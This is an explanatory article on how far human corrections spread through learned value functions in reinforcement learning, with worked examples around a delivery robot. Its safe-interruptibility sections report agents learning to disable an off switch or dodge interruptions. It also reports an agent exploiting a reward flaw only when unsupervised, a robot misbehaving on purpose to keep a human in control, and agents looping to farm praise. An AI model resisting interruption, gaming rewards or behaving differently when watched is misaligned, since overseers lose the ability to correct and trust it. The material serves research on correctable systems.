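# How far one human correction should spread through a learned value function

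## Corrections, value functions and what it means for a correction to spread

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many such systems keep a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead from each situation, and choose actions that lead to situations with high estimates. A correction is feedback from a person about one situation or one output, such as rating a piece of behaviour, briefly taking over the controls or rewriting an answer. The learning algorithm responds by changing stored numbers that the system usually uses in many other situations too. A correction therefore spreads, and it may spread further than the person wanted or not far enough.

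A delivery robot carrying parcels around an office building heads for an open stairwell, and a person catches it and turns it away. The person has corrected the robot at one spot on one floor, but its value estimates for other places may need to change too. The value of the spot a metre back up the corridor should perhaps fall, because it led to the stairwell, but that spot is also on the way to half the offices on the floor. The person would almost certainly want the robot to avoid the stairwell one floor up. It is less clear what should change for another building, which may have a stairwell behind a glass door or a ramp that looks like steps on camera.

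### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual definitions. The computing society ACM called the textbook "still the standard reference in the field" when it announced the 2024 Turing Award.

A state is the information the system has about its surroundings at a given step. For the robot, that might be its floor, position and heading, the camera image, and the parcel on board. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as rolling forward, turning left or stopping. After each action the system receives a reward, which is always a single number, such as +1 for a delivered parcel, 0 for an ordinary step and a negative number for a fall. Human disapproval can be an ordinary reward. For a robot that collects empty soda cans, Sutton and Barto suggest negative rewards when it bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it". The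 policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts about 0.39 times as much as one delivered on the next step. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted in this way. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the system follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

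A state's value can differ from its reward. The patch of floor in front of the stairwell gives no reward in itself, but its V is low if the policy tends to send the robot over the edge and may be high if the policy turns it left towards the mailroom. Q gives each action its own value, low for "forward" and higher for "left". V depends on the policy, so a correction that changes what the robot does also changes the correct V.

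Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an experiment in which a simulated agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for stepping off, and about one action in ten is random. The Q-learning algorithm, which estimates values as if the agent will always take the best action afterwards, learned the short path right along the edge, and random actions sometimes sent the agent over. The Sarsa algorithm, which estimates values for the policy actually in use, including its random actions, learned a longer path well away from the cliff. How bad it is for a robot to stand next to a stairwell therefore depends on what the robot will do next and on whether the value function takes its slips into account.

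### The temporal-difference update

Many systems learn V by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts an estimate after every step. When the robot moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The V(s) on the right is the old estimate for the state the robot has just left. The target is r + γV(s′), the reward from that step plus the discounted estimate for the state the robot has reached. The bracket is the TD error, δ, the gap between the target and the old estimate. It is positive when the step went better than the old estimate implied and negative when it went worse. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the update closes.

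Suppose the patch of floor at the top of the stairs has a value of 0.6. The robot rolls forward, the person catches it, and the designers count a catch as a reward of −1 that ends the trip. No reward follows the end of a trip, so V(s′) is 0 and the target is −1. The TD error is −1.6, and with α = 0.1 the patch's value drops from 0.6 to 0.44.

Small steps guard against bad luck, though they may seem timid after a near fall. Sutton and Barto describe a commuter whose drive takes eight minutes longer than estimated because of a slow truck. With α at one half, the estimate would rise by four minutes, which they think is probably too much because the truck was probably a one-off. A person grabbing a robot at the top of a staircase is usually better evidence than a slow truck, which is a reason to take a larger step for corrections. But a larger step also enlarges any changes the update makes elsewhere.

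The target contains an estimate, V(s′), so TD learning updates one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping. The alternative, which Sutton and Barto call a Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the trip is over and use the actual return. Bootstrapping matters for corrections because the newly lowered value at the top of the stairs will be part of the target the next time the robot comes down the corridor.

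### Where a correction enters

"Correction" has a wide meaning here. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for one of six types of feedback, in which a person replaces a flawed stretch of behaviour with a better one. The other five are ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and two kinds of description. Which stored quantity changes first matters most for how far a correction spreads. Often it is a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour or, for a language model, answers.

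| Form of correction | Example | What changes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | The person gives the trip down the corridor 2 out of 10 | The reward model, or the reward itself if the score goes straight in |
| Replacement action | The person steers left where the robot steered ahead | The policy, or the reward model |
| Preference between two behaviours | The person picks the trip that kept clear of the stairs | The reward model |
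| Directly assigned value | The software gives "forward" at the stairwell a low value and "left" a high one | Q |
| Edited text | The person rewrites a sentence in a chatbot's answer | The language model's weights, or the reward model |

A rating doesn't show exactly where the fault lay. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues train their reward model so that its predicted rewards, summed over a rated stretch of up to 50 steps, come close to the person's score. A 2 out of 10 therefore constrains only the sum. Training could match it by lowering the predicted reward a lot for the last step or a little for the whole corridor, and the robot would take very different routes the next day depending on which it did.

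Preferences work through differences. If R_A and R_B are the summed predicted rewards of two trips, the model's probability that the person prefers trip A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Only the gap R_A − R_B affects the result, so the model can fit the preference by raising one trip's score, lowering the other's, or both. Metz and colleagues treat a replaced stretch of behaviour the same way, with the person's version preferred to the robot's original. Steps that appear in both versions cancel out, so a replacement that differs from the original only at the stairwell attributes the fault entirely to the stairwell, which a rating of the whole trip cannot do.

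A system can also learn from a replacement action without using rewards. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a design for an interface that collects several kinds of feedback, describes either training the policy directly to copy the action, or assigning the action the highest possible reward and training the reward model on that. The choice affects how the correction spreads, because some systems train a policy alongside a separate network, the critic, that holds the value function. If only the policy changes, the robot may turn left at the stairwell while its critic still assigns a high value to going ahead, until new experience or a separate update corrects the critic.

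In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) assign values directly, without using a reward. They give high values to the actions a person demonstrates and low values to the actions the person overrides, then use TD learning to propagate those values to the steps the system took unsupervised.

A language model is itself the policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Training on an edited answer changes the model's weights directly, without going through a value function. If the old and new answers are instead used as a losing and a winning example, the correction changes the reward model first and then the language model.

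Corrections also differ in how clearly they specify where they apply. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish feedback about a particular instance from feedback about a general feature. In one of their examples, the owner of a household robot may complain about how it handled the duster just now, or may state the rule that wooden surfaces of a certain type always need a special cleaner. The rule about wood specifies where it applies, as would "keep out of stairwells". A hand on the robot's handle does not, so its range has to come from another source.

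### Reach and intended scope

The reach of a correction is the set of other states or prompts where it changes the system's values or behaviour, together with the size of each change. Reach is a property of the system, and an engineer can in principle measure it by running the system on the same states or prompts before and after the correction and comparing the results.

The intended scope of a correction is the set of situations to which the person would want it to apply. It depends on the person, so inspecting the network will not reveal it. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for factual edits to language models. In its example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to a question about who is the British prime minister. The scope includes rewordings of the question and also the true-or-false claim that Theresa May holds the office,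 even though the answer to that is "false" rather than a name. Cases near the boundary are difficult. An edit to the recorded class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, should not change the answer for the USS Sumner, even though the two questions are almost identically worded.

Logic determines much of the scope of a factual edit, since an input is in scope if the edit changes its correct answer. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they train their editor on examples that mark which inputs should change and which should not. Logic helps less in the stairwell case. Whether the robot should also avoid ramps depends on why the person intervened, which can't be determined from the catch alone.

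Resemblance is a poor guide to how far a correction should spread, because states that look alike can need different values. In an exercise on tic-tac-toe, Sutton and Barto ask whether board positions that are mirror images of each other should share one value. They should not if the opponent plays well on one side of the board and badly on the other, because two positions that are the same by the rules then offer different chances of winning. Likewise, two stairwells may look identical to the camera although one has a gate that is always shut.

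A correction overgeneralizes when it reaches beyond its intended scope, as when the robot starts refusing to go through any doorway. It undergeneralizes when it doesn't cover the whole scope, as when the robot avoids this stairwell but rolls into the one upstairs. Small changes in value outside the scope may be harmless. If the policy picks the action with the highest value, its behaviour there changes only when a different action has the highest value.

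A correction that works at the corrected point can still spread too little or too far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, edited a model that answers questions about images and kept only the edits that worked on the original request. Of these, 62.2% spread properly. Another 28.6% failed on variants within the scope, such as a reworded question or an altered image, while 7.2% leaked to inputs outside it. These shares depend on the cut-offs for a pass (0.8 on the variants, 0.95 on the unrelated inputs, where 1 means no change). The leakage test used inputs unrelated in meaning to the edit, so edits may well leak more often to near misses like the warship.

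The remaining 2% of edits failed both ways, missing their own variants and disturbing unrelated inputs. The same correction can therefore spread both too far and not far enough. For example, a robot could avoid every doorway on the third floor and still drive down a spiral staircase on the fourth. Making every correction stronger or weaker therefore cannot completely solve the problem.

A correction can spread through bootstrapping and through shared parameters. Bootstrapping passes a lower value at the stairwell back to the states that lead there, one update after another. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update at one stairwell can also immediately change the estimates for stairwells in buildings the robot has never entered.

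## How bootstrapping carries a correction back to earlier states

Suppose the delivery robot keeps its values in a table, with a separate entry for every state. Changing one entry leaves all the others as they were, so a correction can spread only through bootstrapping.

### A corridor of five states

The patches of floor leading to the stairwell are numbered 1 to 5, with state 5 at the top of the stairs. The robot always moves from each patch to the next, γ is 0.9, and the table has settled, so every TD error is zero. A person's correction then lowers V(5) by 1, and we hold V(5) at its new level to keep the arithmetic simple. The target for state 4 is r + 0.9 × V(5), so it falls by 0.9, and V(4) eventually falls by the same amount. V(3) eventually falls by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, V(2) by 0.73 and V(1) by 0.66.

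The correction can take many trips to reach the earlier states. On the first trip after the correction, the robot updates the values of states 1, 2 and 3 before it gets to state 4, so their targets still use the old values. Only state 4 has a new target. With a step size of 0.5, its value falls by 0.45, which is half the gap to that target. The value of state 3 first changes on the second trip, and the value of state 1 only on the fourth.

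| Trips since the correction | Fall in V(4) | Fall in V(3) | Fall in V(2) | Fall in V(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

An engineer will therefore measure a much shorter reach after one trip than after ten, even if nobody gives more feedback in between. The reach also depends on the order of the updates. If the robot stores the trip and replays it from the last step to the first, all four values move in a single pass, by 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04.

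Forks in the route weaken the effect. If the robot continues from state 4 to the stairwell on only 30% of trips and turns off to the mailroom on the rest, V(4) eventually falls by 0.27 instead of 0.9.

### How far back, and how fast

A correction shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back, so after n steps a fraction γⁿ remains. Setting γⁿ to one half gives the half-life of a correction in steps:

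n = ln 0.5 / ln γ

A correction's half-life is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the robot plans further ahead also makes every correction reach about ten times as far back.

The length of a step matters as much as γ. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe an earlier system with γ = 0.99 and 5-millisecond steps, in which a reward one second ahead was discounted to about 0.134 of its value, a half-life of about a third of a second. Steps in Knox and Stone's own experiments lasted about 800 milliseconds, and at that length the same γ gives a half-life of 55 seconds.

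TD(λ), a standard extension of TD learning in Sutton and Barto's textbook, speeds up the spread. Each state has an eligibility trace, e(s), a number that rises by 1 when the robot visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Every TD error then updates all the states with a trace, not just the latest one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary update. At λ = 0.8, the first trip after the correction lowers states 4, 3, 2 and 1 by 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.17, whereas the ordinary update changes only state 4. If the policy stays fixed, the table converges to the same values for any λ, so λ changes how fast the correction spreads but not how far it eventually spreads. Traces exist only for states on the current trip, so the values for a side corridor that leads to the same stairwell don't change until the robot next drives down it.

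### What the maximum lets through

The robot in the five-state corridor had no choice of action. Usually it has several, and Q-learning puts only the best of them into the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose that at the top of the stairs "forward" has a value of 0.8 and "left" a value of 0.7, and a correction cuts "forward" to 0.2. The best available value falls by only 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.7, and the value of the step leading to that state eventually falls by 0.09. The remaining 0.5 of the cut has no effect on earlier states, because the robot can turn left instead.

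This is probably close to what the person wanted, since the corridor also leads to half the offices on the floor. If turning left had been worth only 0.1, "forward" would still have been the best action after the cut, and the value of the step before would have fallen by 0.54. Because of the maximum, a downward correction spreads to earlier states only where the robot has no good alternative.

The alternative has to avoid the stairs, though. If the robot can also steer "forward and slightly left", which has a value of 0.79 but also leads down the stairs, the state's value drops by only 0.01. The robot will try the new angle next time, and the person will have to catch it again.

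An upward correction does not change earlier values if the action it raises is still not the best. If the person's praise raises "left" from 0.7 to 0.78 while "forward" stays at 0.8, the state's value stays at 0.8 and the robot still goes forward. Raising "left" to 0.9 raises the state's value by 0.1 and the value one step earlier by 0.09. A correction can also change behaviour without changing earlier values. If it lowers "forward" to 0.2 and raises "left" to 0.8, the robot turns left from then on, but the state's value is still 0.8.

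Overgenerous feedback therefore spreads further than overharsh feedback. Wrongly raising the best action's value by 0.6 adds 0.54 to the value of the step before, whereas wrongly lowering it by 0.6 subtracts only 0.09 if the runner-up is 0.1 behind.

### When a person overrides the robot

A person can also correct the robot by overriding its action, without giving a reward or directly changing a stored value. Whether earlier states then lose value depends on the algorithm. Sarsa's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action taken, even if a person forced it.

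Say the robot often reaches a busy doorway where going ahead is worth 0.8 and stopping is worth 0.1, and a person makes it stop half the time. Q-learning passes back a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whatever the person does. Sarsa passes back 0.9 times the average of 0.8 and 0.1, or about 0.41. If a detour worth 0.5 avoids the doorway, the Sarsa robot will learn to take it, and the person will no longer be able to stop it at the doorway.

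Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot's learning treats these interruptions as part of the task, it undervalues working outside and has more reason to stay indoors.

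Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than to the environment. Roughly, a system is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the system can repeatedly collect a reward of 0.9, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also collect 1 and move to the second state, where it can collect another 1 unless someone interrupts and forces an action that gives a reward of 0. Without interruptions, always collecting 1 is worth 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, that value falls to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau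 and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa's target, which now uses an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the action the person forced.

The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that the system can get from any state to any other. A wheeled robot at the bottom of a staircase does not meet the second condition, because it cannot climb the stairs. The proofs also assume that rewards are bounded, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the system keeps trying every action in every state forever.

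That last condition conflicts with reliable interruption, because a person who always stops the robot at the stairwell prevents it from ever trying "forward" there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail. A button press at step t takes effect with a probability that slowly rises to 1, such as 1 − c/log t with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of schedule. They note that it guards against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and think practical systems could use a faster one.

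Safe interruptibility also rests on the assumption that the reward function is already correct. In the warehouse this is reasonable, since rain has nothing to do with whether carrying boxes is a good idea. At the stairwell the person steps in because the robot is doing something wrong. If the reward function doesn't penalize falls, a Q-learning robot that the person steers away will go on valuing the route over the edge, and the correction will have undergeneralized. Counting each catch as a reward of −1 avoids this, because Q-learning and Sarsa both put rewards in their targets. (Methods that learn from takeovers go further and treat the override itself as evidence about which actions were good.)

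### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the theory on neural networks in a small simulated warehouse. To reach the goal, the agent goes through a corridor with an interruption tile. On half of the trips, the tile holds the agent in place until the trip ends, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent can also take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but a safely interruptible agent should not press it.

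After a million training steps, A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, had learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, had not. Rainbow's result required a small code change so that when the interruption replaces the agent's "left" with "up", the update records "up". If the update records "left", going left appears to fail half the time, and Rainbow again treats the interruption as part of the environment.

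A second test shows a drawback of ignoring overrides. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a pot of gold, and a flask of whisky on the way gives it 5 points but makes 90% of its later actions random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its target is calculated as if the agent will take the best action at every later step. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

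Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or a different one (off-policy, like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation isn't quite right. They compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa that differ only in the next action used in the target. They also tested an evolution strategy, which has no such target and keeps the policies that earn the most reward.

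| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the system's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that was carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None | Yes | No |

No algorithm in the table passes both tests. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get a system to pass both by choosing what it records. If the system logs the action it intended after drinking, the whisky's effects count as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid them. But the designer has to know in advance which disturbances the system should learn from.

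Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which a supervisor simulates the policy first and aborts the real run if the simulated policy exploits a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real run, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real run. It earned more reward, but they argue that Q-learning is preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

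This kind of indifference is in tension with fast spread. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step targets because, with three-step targets, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Longer targets contain more of the actions carried out, including forced ones. The traces in TD(λ) have the same effect unless the algorithm cuts them off at each override. A designer who wants corrections to travel back quickly may therefore also teach the system to avoid interruptions.

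The guarantee also doesn't carry over to several systems that learn side by side. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when the car behind is too close. So the rear car can learn to tailgate, even though nobody has ever interrupted it. For systems that see only their own actions, the paper's remedy is to detect interruptions, remove the affected experience, and learn from the rest.

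### Why TAMER gave the future no weight

Ratings raise a different problem, because a person's approval may already take the future into account. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built a system that learns to predict a trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, so no feedback passes back through bootstrapping at all. (It does divide each key press among the last few actions, but only to allow for the trainer's reaction time.)

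One argument for setting γ to 0 is that a person who approves of a left turn at the stairwell already has its consequences in mind, so the rating is more like a Q value than a reward. Adding up future ratings would then count those consequences twice. Other researchers read such feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the system's usual behaviour. Setting γ to 0 also makes learning much easier, since the system only has to predict ratings. The drawback is that the trainer has to micromanage, because the feedback only covers what to do in each state, not what the task is for.

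Knox and Stone's 2014 article examines the effects of a higher γ. Of 46 trainers in two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback, including some whose Tetris players hardly cleared a line. This becomes a problem if the task ends at the goal, because the agent then stops receiving praise. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any route to the goal is worth. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. A delivery robot whose trainer praises every smooth metre of driving could learn to circle the corridor instead of delivering the parcel.

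The first experiment used 19 reward models that people had trained on mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents were collecting more predicted approval while doing worse at the task. However, the people had given this feedback to agents with γ = 0, and might have behaved differently with agents that looked further ahead.

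Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in which 42 people each trained a simulated robot to find water in a 30-state maze, at one of five values of γ. Success fell as γ rose. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers adapted by giving more negative than positive feedback, but this was often not enough. In 35 of the 42 cases, the finished reward model contained at least one positive circuit.

Making all feedback negative would remove the circuits, but the robot would then learn to end the trip as quickly as possible, and falling down the stairs ends it sooner than delivering a parcel. Knox and Stone instead made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it reappeared at the start, and the learning algorithm treated this as an ordinary step, so reaching the goal led to more praise. In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy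 is best, so a generous trainer does less harm.

With this change, robots trained at γ = 0.99 did about as well as those trained at lower values. They also coped better with situations the trainer hadn't covered, because the feedback had spread to states nobody had rated. Knox and Stone tested the robots that had learned the task by starting them from ten states off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

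The fix depended on updating every state in the maze about 40 times per step, which is impractical in a large environment. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on states near the robot, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. All values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so the robot rated places it had already visited above places it hadn't, and kept going back to them. For practical use, they recommended a γ close to 0 until someone solves this problem.

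## Which steps around a human takeover should gain or lose value

In a takeover, a person acts in the system's place. Nobody assigns a reward, so the designer of the learning algorithm has to decide which surrounding steps should gain value and which should lose it. Researchers have made very different choices, some of which contradict each other.

Suppose the delivery robot leaves the lift and drives 20 steps down the corridor without a mistake, then veers off course towards the stairwell for five steps. A person grabs a joystick, steers the robot back for ten steps and lets go. The robot then drives another 20 steps and delivers its parcel.

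### When every step shares in the success

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms that later papers often use as a baseline. HIL-SERL gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and applies the same TD update to every step, including those around a human takeover. Takeover steps differ only in how often training uses them. The system keeps them in a second buffer with some demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from it. The robots reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, usually within 2.5 hours of training.

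Under this scheme, the faulty steps can gain value from the delivery. At γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 after 10 steps of rescue and 20 of driving makes the last faulty step worth about 0.55. Turning left there and reaching the office in 20 steps would have been worth 0.67. The critic has to learn this difference of 0.12 between a near fall and a good turn.

HIL-SERL's targets use the next action the robot's own policy would choose, so the person's steering doesn't enter the target directly. But at the top of the stairs, the robot has no record of where its own action would have led, because the person prevented that action. The critic has to extrapolate, and its closest evidence may be the person's successful action at the same spot. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training.

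Whether a high value for the faulty steps is a mistake depends on what the value should estimate. If the robot can now make the same recovery alone, the parcel will still arrive, only later, and 0.55 is correct. If the robot can't, 0.55 is too high because it counts the person's recovery as the robot's. And if the person objects to near falls even when they end well, a value that estimates only delivery won't reflect that.

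One remedy is to leave the doubtful steps unlabeled. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict success. When a person has taken over, they label only the steps the robot takes alone after the last takeover. The robot's earlier steps get no label, because a later success would reinforce the mistakes that led to the takeover. The person's steps get no label either, because a later failure would penalize the correction. The robot learns to imitate the person's steps instead.

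On three two-armed tasks, such as zipping up a pencil pouch, success rates rose from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88% and 12% to 38%. The method also trains a second estimate, of how quickly the robot will finish, so the gains can't all be attributed to the labelling rule. The drawback is that the success critic learns nothing directly from the steps before the takeover, so if a person steers the robot left after it veers right, the robot has an example of turning left but no evidence that veering right was bad.

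### Fixed values for the two actions

Proxy Value Propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, does without rewards altogether. During a takeover the software records both the person's action, a_h, and the action the robot would have taken, a_r. Training then minimizes

J = E[(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)²] + E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²]

The first average covers the takeover steps and sets the labels, +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it overrode. The second covers all steps and is the squared TD error without the reward.

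Peng and colleagues explain why treating +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards fails. A TD target needs the next state, and nobody knows where the overridden action would have led, so the −1 can't enter any target. Only the +1 remains, and the robot earns it for every step the person drives. At γ = 0.9, a ten-step takeover is worth about 6.5 in discounted reward, and the robot can get one by misbehaving. In preliminary experiments, the robot learned nothing useful however much the person helped, because it kept behaving badly to keep the person in control.

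Fixed labels largely avoid this. A long takeover is worth no more than a short one, because the label caps the value of each human action at about 1. The action that provoked the takeover is also labeled −1, so the robot can't gain by repeating it.

The step before the takeover still gains value. At the top of the stairs, the best available action is now the person's left turn, worth about 1. At γ = 0.9, the step that led there gets a target of 0.9, and earlier steps in the corridor get progressively smaller values. The −1 doesn't propagate back because the target uses only the highest-valued action. All but the last of the five faulty steps can therefore end up with higher values than the ordinary steps before them.

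This does no harm if only the last action was wrong, because the robot drives to the same spot, turns left as the person did, and carries on. It is a problem if the approach itself was the mistake. Suppose the robot could have turned off earlier into a side corridor where nobody has ever had to intervene, and the nearest human demonstration is ten steps further on. The side corridor is then worth about 0.35, so the robot instead drives to the edge of the stairs and turns there. Without a task reward, the value mostly measures how soon the robot will reach a place where a person has shown it what to do.

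In driving, those places tend to lie on the way to the destination, which may be why the method works well there. Peng and colleagues trained simulated cars for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for 37% of them, and the cars then completed 86% of test drives on their own. Without the TD term, they completed 22%. The method therefore needed to spread value to unlabelled steps, even though this also raises the value of the steps leading up to a takeover. The method assumes that the person always demonstrates good actions, and Peng and colleagues report that poor ones damage learning.

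A gentler version fixes only the order of the actions. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, ask a person to look through recorded behaviour and replace individual actions. Their loss for each replaced action is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_h)

where l(a) is 0 for the person's action and a fixed margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero once the person's action beats all others by the margin. If "forward" is worth 0.8, "left" 0.7 and the margin is 0.05, moving both by equal amounts takes them to 0.725 and 0.775. The best value in that state has then changed by only 0.025, so almost nothing travels back. Proxy Value Propagation would have raised it to about 1. The level of the values comes from an approximate task reward instead, which can also outweigh a bad correction.

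### Penalizing the approach

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, lowers the value of the steps before a takeover. It gives a reward of −1 to the step that leads into the takeover and 0 to every other step, including the person's own. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns values from these rewards. At γ = 0.9, the value of the step that leads into the takeover falls towards −1, and the value of the step before it falls towards −0.9 unless the robot learns to avoid the takeover in between.

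RLIF argues that people can often spot a mistake that they can't correct well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation. RLIF therefore assumes only that takeovers are more likely when the robot is doing badly, not that the person acts well after taking over.

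To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors who judge better than they act, giving each one a policy for acting and a separate value function for judging. The supervisor took over with a probability of about 0.95 when it rated its own action above the robot's by more than a threshold δ, and about 0.05 otherwise. In one task, a simulated two-legged walker, the supervisor's own policy reached only about 20% of a reference score. RLIF reached 103%, while HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to copy the actions from takeovers, reached 12%. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF reached only 19%, so nearly all the useful information was in the timing.

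The theory gives the same picture. Let π* be the best policy, π_ref the policy behind the supervisor's judgement and π_exp the one the supervisor acts by. RLIF's shortfall from the best policy is at most

min{V(π*) − V(π_ref), V(π*) − V(π_exp)} + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε is how often the learned policy disagrees with the supervisor's. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only the second difference, so it gets worse as the supervisor's driving gets worse. With a real person supervising a real arm, RLIF learned to insert a tight-fitting peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

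RLIF deliberately gives up the indifference to interruption that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to guarantee. If people take over because of rain outside the warehouse, rather than anything the robot did, RLIF will teach the robot to stay indoors. RLIF also gives no reward for finishing the task, so a robot that never leaves the lift gets a total of 0, the highest possible score, unless people take over because it is standing still.

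A newer method keeps the task reward and spreads the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts λρⁱ from the reward of the step i places before the last faulty step, for a fixed number of steps. The penalty shrinks with distance because it is less certain that earlier steps caused the takeover. It applies only to the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties from a bad run don't outweigh the reward for success.

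A reward penalty that shrinks for earlier steps doesn't necessarily lower their values by less. Suppose the last of three penalized steps loses λ = 0.1 in reward, and each earlier step loses ρ = 0.5 times as much as the one after it. The reward penalties, from last step to first, are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. But each step's value also includes the discounted penalties that come after it. With γ = 0.9, the values fall by 0.1, 0.14 and 0.15, as long as the robot would continue the same way. The earliest step loses the most value, even though the evidence against it is weakest. In the paper's experiments, the penalty substantially sped up training, but copying the person's actions mattered more to the final performance.

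### How people behave when they take over

These methods depend on assumptions about when people intervene and how well they steer. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, for 24 runs and about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers trained reference critics for the same tasks and used them to score every action by the person or the robot.

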